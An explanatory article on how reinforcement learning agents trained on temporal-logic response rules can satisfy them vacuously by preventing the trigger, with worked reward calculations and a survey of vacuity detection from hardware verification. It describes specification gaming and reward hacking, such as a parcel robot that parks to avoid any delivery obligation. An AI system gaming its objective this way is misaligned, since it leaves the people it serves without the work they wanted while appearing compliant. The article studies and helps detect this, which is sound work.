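# When a learning agent satisfies "if a request occurs, respond" by preventing the request

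## What does a conditional response specification ask of a learning agent?

A conditional response specification is a rule of the form "always, if the trigger occurs, the response eventually follows". Engineers write such rules for software and robots. For example, a server that asks to register must eventually get its registration, and a robot that picks up a parcel must eventually deliver it. Researchers also use these rules to set tasks for reinforcement learning agents, which are programs that learn by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. An agent can meet the rule by responding whenever the trigger occurs, or by acting so that the trigger never occurs and no response is required. Logicians call the "if" part of a conditional its antecedent, so the second method is called antecedent avoidance.

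### Policies, traces and satisfaction

At each step, a reinforcement learning agent chooses an action based on the environment's current state, and the environment moves to a new state, often with some randomness. The agent's policy is its learned rule for choosing actions, which assigns a probability to each action available in each state. An episode is one run from a starting state to a final step.

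A logical rule refers to states through a labelling function, supplied by the designer, which lists the basic facts that hold in each state, such as picked_up or spill. Bacchiani (2026) points out in *Satisfaction Is Not Explanation*, a study of what logical rules contribute to trained agents, that a rule can refer to the environment only through these labels. The sequence of labels from one episode is a trace. A robot that stays parked all day because its battery is flat may produce the same trace as one that stays parked because parking earned it the maximum score in training.

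A trace either satisfies a rule or violates it. A policy can produce many different traces, so we judge it by its satisfaction probability, the chance that a run produces a trace that satisfies the rule. *SpecRLBench* (Guo, İşik and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for agents that follow logical specifications, defines this probability as the expected score when each run scores 1 if its trace satisfies the rule and 0 if not. Under the paper's definition, a policy is optimal if it maximizes this probability, regardless of how it does so.

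### Reading G(p → F d)

Linear temporal logic adds operators for time to ordinary logic. G means "always", so G x is true at a step if x holds at that step and at every later one. F means "eventually", so F x is true at a step if x holds at that step or at some later one. Many papers write G as a box and F as a diamond. The formula G(p → F d) means "always, if p, then eventually d", where p is the trigger and d is the response.

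The arrow needs more care than the two operators. It stands for what logicians call material implication, and this table is its whole meaning:

| p | d | if p then d |
|---|---|---|
| true | true | true |
| true | false | **false** |
| false | true | true |
| false | false | true |

The arrow excludes only one combination, p without d, and allows every other, including both rows in which p is false. It doesn't require any connection between p and d, whereas in ordinary speech "if you break it, you pay for it" suggests some connection between breaking and paying.

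In the full rule F d takes the place of d, and G repeats the check at every step. Three traces of four steps each, for a robot under the rule G(picked_up → F delivered), show the result:

| Trace | Step 0 | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No pick-up | – | – | – | – | satisfies |
| Pick-up, then delivery | – | picked_up | – | delivered | satisfies |
| Pick-up, no delivery | – | picked_up | – | – | **violates** |

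If the robot picks up a parcel at step 1 and delivers it at step 3, "eventually delivered" is true at step 1, so the check passes there. It passes at the other steps because the robot picks nothing up. If no delivery follows, the check fails at step 1, and a single failure makes G false. If the robot never picks anything up, the "if" part is false at all four steps, so the check passes at each one. In Bacchiani's version of this example, which uses a request and a grant, G(req → F grant) holds on any trace without a request, whether or not a grant would have followed one.

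Whether "eventually" has a deadline depends on the version of the logic. The original version describes endless runs, in which the response can always come later. Bacchiani uses a version for finite traces because training episodes end. In that version, the last step is the deadline. A robot that picks up a parcel at step 3 and is still holding it when the episode ends has violated the rule.

On finite traces the rule therefore holds in exactly two cases. Either the trigger never occurs, or a response comes at or after the last trigger. That splits the satisfaction probability into a sum:

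satisfaction probability = Pr(no trigger) + Pr(trigger occurs, and a response comes at or after the last one)

Both terms count equally, so a policy can reach a satisfaction probability of 1 through either term alone or any mixture of the two. When all of that probability comes from "no trigger", the choice of d doesn't matter. The parked robot would still satisfy the rule if "delivered" were replaced with a condition it could never meet. This is vacuous satisfaction, in which part of the formula has no effect on whether the formula is satisfied.

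### A parcel robot and a cleaning robot

Suppose a warehouse owner trains a parcel robot under G(picked_up → F delivered), and a café owner trains a cleaning robot under G(spill → F cleaned). The cleaning robot moves among tables and carries a bucket, so it can cause spills itself. The two rules are the same formula with different labels, so a learning algorithm that works from the formula has no basis for treating them differently.

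The parcel robot can satisfy its specification with probability 1 by staying in its charging bay, since it owes no delivery if it picks up nothing, but it is then useless to the warehouse owner. The cleaning robot can drive slowly and keep well clear of the tables. If nobody else spills anything, it also satisfies its specification with probability 1, without ever cleaning a floor. The café owner should be happy with this, and probably happier than with a robot that knocks over drinks and mops them up promptly.

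The cleaning robot's behaviour is hazard avoidance, meaning antecedent avoidance that the designer would endorse because the trigger is itself unwanted. The parcel robot's behaviour is gaming, because it satisfies the formula in a way the designer would reject. Both terms describe whether the behaviour fits the designer's wishes, and "gaming" does not imply that the parcel robot understood those wishes and set out to get round them.

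Common sense fills in what the formula leaves out in the parcel and spill examples, but it cannot always do so. Bacchiani describes a small grid world in which the agent must reach a goal, avoid holes, and obey G(act → F reset). Two eight-move routes reach the goal. One passes through a square labelled "act" and later one labelled "reset", while the other never touches "act". Both satisfy the whole specification with probability 1 and earn the same ordinary task reward. Skipping "act" is prudent if "act" means arming a dangerous device, but idle if "act" means starting a job that somebody needs done. The labels are bare names, so the formula doesn't determine which reading is right.

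Designers can add requirements to the specification. When Guo and colleagues test rules of this type, the examples they list also require the agent to visit the trigger region infinitely often (G F p), so it can no longer comply by staying away. This addition would suit the parcel robot, at least in a warehouse that never runs out of parcels, but it would require the café robot to ensure that drinks keep spilling on the floor.

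### Who controls the trigger

An agent can avoid a trigger only if it has some influence over it. In *Temporal-Logic-Based Reactive Mission and Motion Planning*, Kress-Gazit, Fainekos and Pappas (2009) sort the basic facts in a robot's specification by whether the robot or the environment sets them. Robot propositions describe where the robot is and what it is doing, while sensor propositions report what the environment is doing. Under this classification, picked_up is a robot proposition because the robot can make it true or keep it false at will. A leak from a ceiling pipe belongs to the environment, so a robot that can't affect the plumbing must mop up any leak that occurs to satisfy "if there is a leak, mop it up".

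The label "spill" doesn't fit neatly into either category, because a burst pipe, a customer's elbow or the robot's own bucket can cause one. So the cleaning robot may well both prevent the spills it would have caused and clean up the ones it could not prevent.

A robot may be able to influence a proposition even if the specification calls it a sensor proposition. In the framework of Kress-Gazit and colleagues, assumptions about the next sensor readings may depend on what the robot is doing now. They also observe that one robot is part of another robot's environment, so one may produce the trigger that the other observes.

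Robot designers tend to be stricter about who responds than about what triggers the response. *Specification Patterns for Robotic Missions* (Menghi, Tsigkanos and colleagues, 2019) catalogues 22 rule templates based on 245 mission requirements from the robotics literature. Its "Delayed Reaction" template is exactly G(p → F d). The response must be a location or an action of the robot, but the trigger can also be any condition of the environment.

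The trigger can also be something a person wants. In a hospital scenario that Menghi and colleagues developed with Bosch and PAL Robotics, a nurse or doctor needs items such as towels, and one robot loads them onto another, which delivers them. The need arises with the staff, but a robot that is slow or hard to find might still get fewer requests. An agent can therefore have partial influence over a trigger, including through other people's decisions.

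### Where the rule comes from and how it becomes a reward

The response rule is older than its use in machine learning. Dwyer, Avrunin and Corbett collected 555 specifications for *Patterns in Property Specifications for Finite-State Verification* (1999), drawing on at least 35 sources in fields from hardware protocols to avionics. Of these, 92% fitted one of a few patterns. The most common was "Response", with 245 cases, 241 of which applied to the entire run of the system. They trace the idea to the "leads-to" operator that Susan Owicki and Leslie Lamport introduced in 1982. In the survey's online catalogue, *Property Pattern Mappings for LTL* gives the formula as [](P -> <>S), which is G(p → F d) in different notation.

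Another page of the catalogue, *Response Property Pattern*, suggests that the pattern is most commonly used to require that a system grant a resource after a request for it. The page also notes that the pattern allows a response to occur without any trigger and allows one response to serve for several triggers. On a literal reading, a parcel robot that picks up three parcels and then delivers one has done what the rule requires.

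This looseness matters less in verification, the purpose for which Dwyer and colleagues made the catalogue. A verification tool checks whether the rule holds in a model of an already designed system, and it does not change the system to make the rule hold. In reinforcement learning, the rule stays fixed and the agent's behaviour changes until it fits, so training can find any loophole in the rule.

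In *Environment-Independent Task Specifications via GLTL*, Littman, Topcu and colleagues (2017) propose that designers state a task in temporal logic and let the agent maximise the probability of satisfying it. They argue that hand-written rewards are fragile. In their example, an agent chooses between a route that is certain to hit an obstacle once and a route that risks leaving it permanently stuck against an obstacle. The designer wants the best chance of arriving without any collision, which only the risky route offers. When the risk is 10%, a moderate penalty for collisions leads the agent to take the risky route. When the risk is 30%, no penalty of any size does, because a stuck agent is penalised at every step.

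To train an agent on that objective, software has to turn the formula into reward. Adalat, Hamel-De le Court and Belardinelli (2026), in *Learning Rational Strategies for Temporal Objectives in Multi-Agent Systems*, do this by compiling the formula into an automaton, a small machine with a few internal states that updates each time a new label arrives. The reward is 1 if the episode ends with the automaton in a state designated as accepting, and 0 otherwise. They prove that the expected reward equals the satisfaction probability, so maximising the expected reward also maximises that probability.

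For G(p → F d), the automaton needs only two states, "nothing owed" and "response owed". It starts in "nothing owed", which is accepting. A trigger without a simultaneous response moves it to "response owed", which is not accepting, and a response moves it back. With the parcel robot parked, the automaton never leaves "nothing owed", so the robot collects the full reward.

The learner usually works on a state that combines the environment's state with the automaton's, so the policy can take account of which responses are still due. According to *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026), most existing work takes this approach, though defining the reward properly remains a crucial obstacle. In *Expressive Temporal Specifications for Reward Monitoring*, Adalat and Belardinelli (2026) give rewards during the episode instead of only at its end, in graded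 amounts that reflect how far the trace satisfies the formula so far. Bacchiani also lists arrangements in which developers use the formula only as a final test, not in training, or run it beside the learner as a monitor that can block actions.

Under any of these arrangements, the formula treats "no trigger" and "trigger with response" as equal and separates only "trigger without response" from them. The warehouse owner would prefer one of the two equal outcomes, and the café owner would prefer the other. Each has an outcome ranking, an order of preference among the three outcomes, but neither has written it down. When is preventing the trigger a good solution to the designer's problem, and when is it gaming the specification?

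## Why would a learning agent prefer to avoid the trigger?

The formula treats avoiding and responding as equal, so any preference for avoidance must come from how reliably the agent can respond, how much reward it loses by responding, which behaviour it happens to learn first, or how software converts the formula into a score. "Prefer" here means only that avoidance earns more reward than responding, or that training reaches it sooner. None of these causes depends on whether the designer wanted the trigger, so they affect the parcel robot and the cleaning robot in the same way.

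### The risk of failing to respond

A parcel robot may drop its load or run out of battery on the way. Suppose that once it has picked up a parcel, the robot delivers it with probability q. Its satisfaction probability is then q if it tries and 1 if it stays in its charging bay. An agent that maximises only satisfaction probability will stay in the bay even if q is 0.999.

Warehouse owners usually reward deliveries as well, so two incentives compete. As an illustration with invented numbers, let the robot handle at most one parcel per episode. It receives a satisfaction bonus λ if the run satisfies the rule and a delivery reward R if the parcel arrives, and it pays an effort cost c if it tries. Its expected returns are:

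- avoiding: λ
- trying: λq + Rq − c

Trying wins only if Rq − c > λ(1 − q). The left side is the expected profit from the delivery. The right side is the expected loss of bonus from failed deliveries. With c = 1, the delivery reward R must exceed these values before trying wins:

| Satisfaction bonus | q = 0.95 | q = 0.99 | q = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| λ = 10 | 1.58 | 1.11 | 1 |
| λ = 100 | 6.32 | 2.02 | 1 |
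| λ = 1,000 | 53.68 | 11.11 | 1 |

Weighting the rule more heavily makes avoidance more attractive. Suppose that R = 5 and q = 0.95, and that the owner raises λ from 50 to 100 to reduce the number of lost parcels. At λ = 50, trying returns 51.25 and avoiding returns 50, so the robot delivers. At λ = 100, trying returns 98.75 and avoiding returns 100, so the robot parks and makes no deliveries.

Some training frameworks make this weight an explicit setting. *On Tackling Complex Tasks with Reward Machines and Signal Temporal Logics* (Gómez Ruiz, Dang and Donzé, 2026) uses reward machines, which are small state machines that give rewards when events change their state. The framework can run several machines at once and adds up their rewards, with a weight for each machine. A designer who uses one machine for the rule and another for the deliveries has to choose something like λ.

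For the cleaning robot, the same inequality gives the result the café owner wants. The robot gets no extra reward for mopping up a spill it caused, so R = 0 and avoiding spills is the better policy at every λ.

### The cost of responding

If delivery never fails, the bonus doesn't affect the comparison, and trying is better whenever R exceeds c. An agent that trains on the formula alone has R = 0, so any positive cost makes avoidance strictly better.

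Such penalties are common in standard tasks. In the grid world that Gómez Ruiz and colleagues start from, the built-in reward for opening a door falls from nearly 1 to 0.1 as the agent takes more steps. Varnai and Dimarogonas (2020), in *On Robustness Metrics for Learning STL Tasks*, trained a simulated robot to keep visiting two regions while using as little control energy as possible, and the best feasible route used 2.02 units. If the robot had only needed to respond to an avoidable trigger, it could have stood still and used no energy.

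### Learning to avoid before learning to respond

The calculations above use the robot's reliability after training, but early in training it is much worse at delivering. With λ = 10, R = 5 and c = 1, an untrained robot that delivers one parcel in five would get a return of 2 from trying and 10 from avoiding. Trying would return 13.25 at 95% reliability, but it is better than avoiding only once the robot delivers more than about 73% of its parcels. Picking up parcels is therefore the worse choice for a long stretch of training.

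Many learners never get past the early period of failed deliveries. A typical learner keeps a running estimate of the reward from each action and mostly takes the action with the highest estimate. After a few failed deliveries, the estimate for picking up a parcel drops below the estimate for staying in the bay. From then on, the robot picks up parcels only when it acts at random, and training schedules usually make random actions rarer over time (from 30% to 2% of actions in Bacchiani's experiments). The robot practises deliveries less and less, so its reliability stays low and nothing corrects the low estimate.

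A well-known benchmark, in which a car starts at the bottom of a valley, has the same structure. *Model-based Reinforcement Learning from Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (Kapoor, Balakrishnan and Deshmukh, 2020) describes its usual reward. The car loses reward at each step for the force it applies and gets a reward of 100 only if it reaches the top of the hill, so a car that pushes and fails ends up with less than a car that never moves.

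There is little direct evidence of this mechanism for response rules. The closest comes from Bacchiani's grid world with the "act" and "reset" squares. Its two routes are equally long and moves never fail, so neither route is riskier or takes more effort. Still, agents rewarded only at the end of a satisfying run avoided "act" more than comparable agents did. A plausible reason is that a partly trained agent that reaches "act" can still miss "reset", so its early successes come mostly from runs that avoided "act". However, the experiment compared finished policies and did not track the order in which the agents learned.

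Agents that also received intermediate rewards showed the opposite tendency. At each step, the intermediate reward equalled the change in a measure of progress towards satisfying the formula. Over a whole run, these rewards add up to the measure's final value minus its starting value. Bacchiani proves that adding them leaves the set of optimal policies unchanged, so avoidance remains as good as responding. They can still affect which optimal policy training finds.

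Better training can therefore help only if R is large enough that trying eventually brings more reward than staying parked. In that case, the parked robot is at a local optimum, where small changes to its policy make things worse although a much better policy exists. Gómez Ruiz and colleagues suggest writing a formula that detects when a learner is stuck in this way and ends the episode. In *Temporal Behavior Trees for Reinforcement Learning*, Krsmanović and Finkbeiner (2026) train an agent on the parts of a task before the whole, moving on once it scores well enough on the current part. The robot practises each part of the parcel job if the designer writes it as a sequence, "pick up, then deliver". A single response rule, however, forms only one stage, which a parked robot would pass.

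If R = 0, more practice doesn't help in the same way. The parked robot already has an optimal policy.

### How graded scores reward distance from the trigger

So far a run has either satisfied the rule or violated it. Signal temporal logic (STL) applies "always" and "eventually" to measured quantities such as speed or distance, often with time limits, and it also produces a graded result. Its robustness score is positive if the run satisfies the formula and negative if the run violates it, and its size shows by how much. Li, Vasile and Belta (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning With Temporal Logic Rewards*, used scores of this kind to train robot arms. The standard definitions are:

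| Formula | Score |
|---|---|
| quantity is above a threshold | quantity minus threshold |
| not A | minus the score of A |
| A and B | the lower of the two scores |
| A or B | the higher of the two scores |
| always A | the lowest score of A over time |
| eventually A | the highest score of A over time |
| if A then B | the higher of (minus the score of A) and (the score of B) |

The last row follows from the others because "if A then B" means "not A, or B". An agent can therefore raise the implication's score by making A, the trigger, more false.

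Suppose the parcel robot triggers its rule by coming within 1 metre of the parcel shelf, and responds by later coming within 1 metre of the delivery desk. Its charging bay is 20 metres from the shelf and 12 metres from the desk.

| Run | Minus trigger score | Response score | Score for the run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stays in the bay | 19 | −11 | 19 |
| Visits the shelf, then stops exactly at the desk | −1 | 1 | 1 |
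| Visits the shelf, then stops 3 metres from the desk | −1 | −2 | −1 |

The first two columns of numbers are for each run's lowest-scoring step, because "always" takes the lowest score over time. A perfect delivery scores 1 and a parked robot scores 19. In a delivery job, the robot's distance from the shelf doesn't benefit the owner. The score would be a sensible measure of safety if the shelf were a cliff edge, since 19 metres of clearance is better than 1.

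The higher-of-two rule also gives the parked robot no credit for progress on the response. Its score rises from 19 to 20 if it moves a metre further from the shelf, but stays at 19 if it moves a metre closer to the desk while keeping its distance from the shelf. Varnai and Dimarogonas describe a similar defect in "and" formulas, where only an improvement in the worst part changes the score. They call this the shadowing problem, and they designed a new score that also credits progress on the other parts. An equivalent change to "or" would give the robot some credit for approaching the desk, but the robot would still earn credit for backing away from the shelf.

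The same split arises in training neural networks on logical rules. *Analyzing Differentiable Fuzzy Implications* (2020) introduces a "consequent ratio", the share of the learning signal from a set of implications that goes to their "then" parts rather than their "if" parts.

### Units can decide which behaviour wins

The trigger and the response often have different physical units, but the score compares them as numbers without units. *Multi-Armed Bandits for Boolean Connectives in Hybrid System Falsification (Extended Version)* (2019), a paper on searching for inputs that make a system violate its specification, gives a car example. The rule amounts to "if the engine exceeds 4,000 rpm, the speed exceeds 20", and its score at each moment is the higher of 4000 − rpm and speed − 20.

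A car that idles at 1,000 rpm scores 3,000 under this rule. A car that exceeds 4,000 rpm only while travelling at 100 scores at most 80, even though it responds very well. If the engineer records engine speed in thousands of rpm instead, the idling car scores 3 and the fast car can still score 80, so the change of units alone changes which behaviour the agent prefers.

*Quantitative Monitoring of Signal First-Order Logic* (2026) suggests dividing each quantity by its known operating range. *Requirement falsification for cyber-physical systems using generative models* (2023) uses a similar car example, with engine speeds up to 4,800 rpm and vehicle speeds up to 120. With those ranges, the idling car would score 0.63 and the fast car up to 0.67. Li and colleagues likewise rescaled the scores for their robot's gripper to match the others. Rescaling prevents an arbitrary choice of units from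 determining which car scores higher, but the designer still has no reason to think the rescaled scores reflect the outcome ranking.

Avoidance doesn't always earn the highest graded score. In a cramped room, the robot might get only 0.2 metres beyond the trigger distance, for a score of 0.2. If a delivery scores 1 when it succeeds and −1 when it fails, and it succeeds 95% of the time, attempting it scores 0.9 on average, which is better than parking. Krsmanović and Finkbeiner point out that when outcomes are random, a policy that usually satisfies the formula by a wide margin can outscore one that always satisfies it narrowly. The policy with the best average score may therefore not be the one most likely to satisfy the formula.

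### Reward machines for signal temporal logic

For a similar reason, Bozkurt, Zhang and Motai (2026), in *Reward Machines for Signal Temporal Logic*, don't train their agents to maximise average robustness. Instead, they translate the STL formula into an automaton with a clock and build a reward machine from it. At each step, the machine gives a reward, up to a fixed maximum, based on how much of its weight is in accepting states. It also records how long each response has been outstanding, so the agent needn't remember the whole run.

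This removes most of the reward for extra distance, but it penalizes delay. In the worked example, a system must return to a target region within one time unit whenever it leaves. The machine's maximum reward per step is 0.1. The machine treats each measurement as slightly uncertain, so a position near the edge of the region counts partly as having left it. When the system is just inside the region and then exactly on its edge, the reward falls from 0.1 to 0.08 and then 0.07, because part of the weight moves to a state in which a return is still due, and that state gives no reward. When the system then moves well inside the region, the reward rises only to 0.09, because the deadline has already passed for part of the weight. A system that stayed well inside the region would have received 0.1 at every step.

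Bozkurt and colleagues prove that a policy with the maximum return of 1 satisfies the formula with probability 1. The converse doesn't hold. A policy that triggers the rule and always answers a few steps later, within the deadline, also satisfies the formula with probability 1, but it earns less than 1 because of the steps in between. So the agent earns more by avoiding the trigger, even if it never fails to answer and movement carries no penalty. This preference suits a system that should stay in its region but not a parcel robot.

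### The early hope that logic would prevent reward hacking

Li and colleagues opened their 2017 paper by describing reward hacking, in which an agent exploits a faulty reward function to earn high returns against the designer's intentions. They blamed improvised rewards that fail to capture what a complex task means, and proposed generating the reward from a formula instead. In 2020, Kapoor and colleagues wrote that reward hacking "has been addressed" by specifying tasks in temporal logic.

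Li and colleagues got better policies from rewards based on logical formulas than from hand-written rewards in two simulated tasks and one in which a real robot put bread in a toaster, although a carefully tuned hand-written reward did about as well on the simplest task. But neither their experiments nor those of Kapoor and colleagues gave the agents a chance to profit from avoiding a trigger. The toaster formula includes the implication "if the gripper has reached the slot, keep it open from then on", but it also requires the gripper to reach the slot eventually. None of the five specifications that Kapoor and colleagues tested contains an implication. Even when a reward matches its formula exactly, the formula may still differ from what the designer wants.

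Recent papers deal more with related problems than with this one. Krsmanović and Finkbeiner dropped an operator meaning "up to n repetitions", because an agent can satisfy it trivially, and replaced it with one that requires a set number of successful repetitions. But they kept the standard STL scores for the formulas inside each subtask, so an agent can still score well on an implication there by staying far from its trigger.

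Bozkurt and colleagues tested a response rule in five simulated control tasks, ranging from balancing a pole on a cart to moving a robotic hand. Whenever the measured position went above 3 or below −3, the agent had to return it to between −2 and 2 within 30 steps. Under standard robustness scoring, their published thresholds give an agent that stays at 0 a score of 3 on this rule, while one that enters either outer region and returns perfectly scores at most 2. But the full specification also required the agent to visit both outer regions in order, and an agent that stays at 0 scores −3 on that requirement. The agents satisfied the full specification at optimal or near-optimal rates. This shows that they can learn to respond when they must trigger the rule, but not what they would do under the response rule alone.

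### When avoidance does not pay

Avoiding the request is no longer better if the task reward is large enough. In the parcel example with q = 0.95, c = 1 and λ = 100, trying is better for any delivery reward above 6.32, although the robot still has to practise enough to reach that reliability.

An agent also gains nothing from avoidance if it can't prevent the trigger. Suppose the café's ceiling leaks whatever the cleaning robot does. The robot can no longer collect λ by avoiding the leak, so it must choose between mopping, which returns λq + Rq − c, and ignoring the water, which returns 0. With R = 0, q = 0.95 and c = 1, mopping returns 8.5 when λ = 10 and 94 when λ = 100, so a heavier weight on the rule strengthens the incentive to respond. Unavoidable leaks also give the robot practice at responding, which makes it less likely to stop learning too early.

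An agent with partial control over the trigger can both prevent it in some cases and respond when it occurs. Suppose careful driving prevents 70% of spills and the robot must mop up the rest. With λ = 10 and at most one spill per episode, the return is 10 without a spill and 8.5 with one. Careful driving therefore returns 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 8.5 = 9.55 on average, compared with 8.5 if a spill always occurs, so the robot learns to keep spills rare as well as to clean them up well. A parcel robot with the same incentives would deliver every parcel that somebody loaded onto it but never fetch one itself.

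## What does a vacuity check tell us about a satisfied rule?

Long before anyone trained a robot on a formula, hardware engineers had to deal with rules that pass because nothing triggers them. They check chip designs with a model checker, a program that examines every possible behaviour of a design and either proves that a rule holds or returns a run that breaks it. That run is evidence of the failure, but Kupferman and Vardi (2003), in *Vacuity detection in temporal model checking*, pointed out that most tools provide no comparable evidence when a check succeeds. The rule may have passed only because its "if" part never came true, which Beatty and Bryant called antecedent failure in 1994.

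In 1997, Beer and colleagues at IBM's research laboratory in Haifa reported that typically 20% of specifications passed vacuously in the first verification runs of a new hardware design. Ball and Kupferman, in *Vacuity in Testing*, quote their further claim that vacuous passes "always point to a real problem" in the design, the specification or the environment. The environment is the engineers' model of whatever feeds signals to the chip. If someone forgets to connect the request line in that model, no request ever arrives, and G(req → F grant) passes even on a chip that can't grant anything. Beer and colleagues based both claims on their own experience, and the 20% applies to first runs, when the models probably contain the most mistakes.

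### Replacing the response with "false"

The check takes a rule that the system already satisfies and makes it harder to satisfy. For G(p → F d) it goes like this:

1. Replace the response d with "false", a condition that can never hold. The rule becomes G(p → F false).
2. Simplify. "Eventually false" is never true, so the implication holds only at steps where p is false. The rule reduces to G(¬p), "the trigger never occurs".
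3. Check whether the system satisfies G(¬p). If it does, it satisfied the original rule vacuously.

Beer and colleagues defined vacuity more generally. Part of a formula has no effect if the system would still pass with any other formula in its place. Nobody can try every replacement, but here it is enough to try "false". Because "false" is the hardest response to provide, a system that passes with "false" in place of d would pass with any formula there.

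Kupferman and Vardi extended the check to every part of a formula. Replacing a trigger with "true" makes the rule hardest to satisfy, because a response is then due at every step. Ball and Kupferman work out that the request rule then becomes GF ack, which means "there is always another acknowledgement to come". A chip that grants continually, whether or not anyone asks, and a cleaning robot that mops all day both satisfy this version.

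The extra replacements can be worth the effort. In *Vacuum Cleaning CTL Formulae*, Purandare and Somenzi examined a circuit for multiplying numbers on which the original IBM method reported no problems. They made 24 replacements in one of its rules, one at a time, and the circuit still passed in 20 cases. When they investigated these cases, they found an input that nobody had set and a calculation that could overflow and corrupt the exponent of the result.

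Researchers have since argued over the definition. In *Robust Vacuity for Branching Temporal Logic*, Gurfinkel and Chechik (2010) point out that under the original definition, adding an unrelated label to the model can turn a vacuous pass into a non-vacuous one. Their own definition removes this defect, but it agrees with the original whenever the part being checked occurs only once in the formula. G(p → F d) contains p once and d once, so these two definitions give the same result for the robots.

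### Interesting witnesses

If G(¬p) fails, the model checker returns a counterexample, which is a run that contains the trigger. The system satisfies the original rule on every run, so a response must follow in this one. Verification researchers call such a run an interesting witness. For a working parcel robot, it would be a run in which the robot picks up a parcel and delivers it, and the warehouse owner could inspect it to see what the robot does.

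One witness is enough for a non-vacuous result. A parcel robot that picks up and delivers a parcel in only one episode out of 1,000 therefore gets the same result as one that works all day. A graded score for the whole policy could distinguish the two.

Testers can also miss the witness. Ball and Kupferman distinguish strong vacuity, where some part of the rule has no effect on any run of the system, from weak vacuity, where it has no effect on any run in the test suite. If engineers run 100 test episodes of the robot that rarely delivers, there is about a 90% chance that they see no pick-up. When they can only test a learned policy, a vacuous result may mean either that the policy never triggers the rule or that they need more runs.

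### Single runs and measured signals

Some rules are vacuous whatever the system does. *A Framework for Inherent Vacuity* (Fisman, Kupferman and colleagues) gives the example "if busy, eventually grant, and if not busy, eventually grant", in which "busy" has no effect. *Formal Requirement Elicitation and Debugging for Testing and Verification of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Dokhanchi, Hoxha and Fainekos, 2016) describes software that looks for such faults. The software found a logical fault in 19 of 87 specifications written by participants in a usability study. The ordinary request rule passes these checks, because whether it holds vacuously depends on the system.

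Dokhanchi and colleagues also defined vacuity for a single recorded run of measured quantities such as speed. Engineers often have to rely on such runs because no algorithm can determine, for every model that combines software with continuous physics, whether the model meets its specification. They call a run vacuous if the trigger never occurs during the period when it could matter.

Working out that period takes care when rules have time limits. Under the rule "during the first 5 seconds, if there is a request, an acknowledgement follows within 10 seconds", a request at second 7 creates no obligation, so the check looks for requests only in the first 5 seconds. When one rule is nested inside another, the periods add up. If the outer rule applies between seconds 1 and 2, and the inner rule applies from 4 to 6 seconds after that, the check looks for the inner trigger between seconds 5 and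 8.

Dokhanchi and colleagues use the check to filter out test runs that never trigger the rule, because they don't consider such runs useful tests. They think engineers should be concerned if a clean test record comes mostly from these runs.

On a single run, the result of a vacuity check depends on which part of the rule the tester replaces. Suppose the parcel robot picks up a parcel at step 1 and delivers it at step 3, the last step. If the tester replaces the trigger with "true", the rule still holds, because at every step a delivery is either happening or still to come. This version of the check would therefore flag a correct delivery as vacuous. Fisman and colleagues use the formula "p or q" to show the underlying difficulty. In any single run that satisfies the formula, at least one of the two is true, and the run would still pass without the other.

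Dokhanchi and colleagues state a theorem that extends this to every formula containing "or", including implications rewritten as "not A, or B". The theorem is false as stated, and their own request rule is a counterexample. Suppose a request comes at second 1, an acknowledgement comes at second 2, and nothing happens afterwards. The run satisfies the rule, but fails it if the tester replaces either the acknowledgement with "false" or the request with "true". Replacing only the response avoids these complications, because a run passes the harder rule exactly when it contains no relevant trigger.

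### Does a vacuous pass mean that something is wrong?

Even in hardware verification, "always" turned out to be too strong. Shoham Ben-David, one of the IBM researchers behind the 1997 report, later worked on a narrower check. In *Vacuity in practice*, Ben-David, Copty and colleagues (2015) note that verifiers do not regard every vacuity as a problem. In a harmless case from Purandare and Somenzi, the check only reveals a shorter way to write a rule about philosophers who share chopsticks.

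Ben-David and colleagues therefore concentrate on temporal antecedent failure, which the 2007 paper *Temporal antecedent failure* introduced. The concept extends antecedent failure to temporal logic, where a condition may take several steps to come true. In their experience, this vacuity always indicates a problem in the model, the environment or the rule. They can also detect it and explain its cause with almost no extra running time.

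A cleaning robot that never spills anything is a case of antecedent failure, which has been found to always indicate a problem, yet the café owner has no reason to complain about the robot.

The difference is who controls the trigger and whether anyone wants it to occur. In the standard hardware example, the environment controls the requests, as Gurfinkel and Chechik note. The chip can't discourage them, and the engineers expect them because the chip is built to grant them. If none ever arrives, somebody has made a mistake. That conclusion depends on a further premise, that the trigger should have occurred, which isn't part of the formula. The premise was true of the engineers' requests, but it is false of spills in a café.

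Here is the substitution test on four robots:

| Robot | Harder rule | Does it hold? | Result | Owner's view |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parcel robot that stays parked | never pick up a parcel | yes | vacuous | useless |
| Parcel robot that delivers | never pick up a parcel | no | not vacuous | good |
| Cleaning robot that avoids spills | never spill | yes | vacuous | good |
| Cleaning robot that spills and mops up | never spill | no | not vacuous | worse |

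The check flags both the parcel robot that never picks up a parcel, which the owner should reject, and the café robot that never spills, which the owner should keep. The café owner might gladly adopt "never spill" as a rule for the robot's own driving, but "never pick up a parcel" would leave the parcel robot with no job to do.

The vacuous result is still useful to the café owner because it shows that the robot's runs contain no evidence that it can mop. The robot may mop very badly when a customer knocks over a cup, and the owner can find out beforehand by pouring some water on the floor. Dokhanchi and colleagues use the check this way, and it works for both robots. A vacuous pass shows that the response is untested, but not that the robot was wrong to avoid the trigger.

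### Building systems that are not vacuous

In reactive synthesis, software builds a system directly from a formula. As in reinforcement learning, any behaviour that satisfies the formula is acceptable. Researchers have proposed using vacuity to narrow the choice. They conjecture that a system that satisfies the formula non-vacuously is likely to be closer to what the user intended.

Their running example is an arbiter, a circuit that shares a resource between two clients. Every request must eventually get a grant, and the circuit must never grant both clients access at once. The smallest circuit that meets this specification has two states and alternates between the clients, whether or not either has asked. It would still meet the specification if the condition "a request occurs" were replaced by "true" for both clients.

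To rule out such circuits, the method adds a second requirement. Every run must still satisfy the specification, but each part of the formula must also have at least one interesting witness, a run that would fail if the hardest replacement took that part's place. A constraint solver searches for a circuit of limited size that meets both requirements. It can then look for another circuit that produces witnesses for all the same input sequences and at least one more. For some specifications this never ends, because there is always a larger and less vacuous circuit.

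The researchers couldn't directly measure closeness to a user's intent, so they took complete specifications for three kinds of arbiter, deleted some of the requirements and ran the method on what remained. In all three cases it produced a circuit that also met the deleted requirements, after three rounds of improvement for one arbiter, four for another and one for the last. In one case the deleted requirements had banned unnecessary grants. These results are encouraging, but three small arbiters are weak evidence for a general claim about intent, and the researchers say the method can't guarantee that it will recover missing requirements.

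Their experiments also couldn't test what happens when a system avoids its triggers. Requests are inputs to an arbiter, so no circuit can prevent them. The method corrected the opposite fault, in which the circuit grants access without a request.

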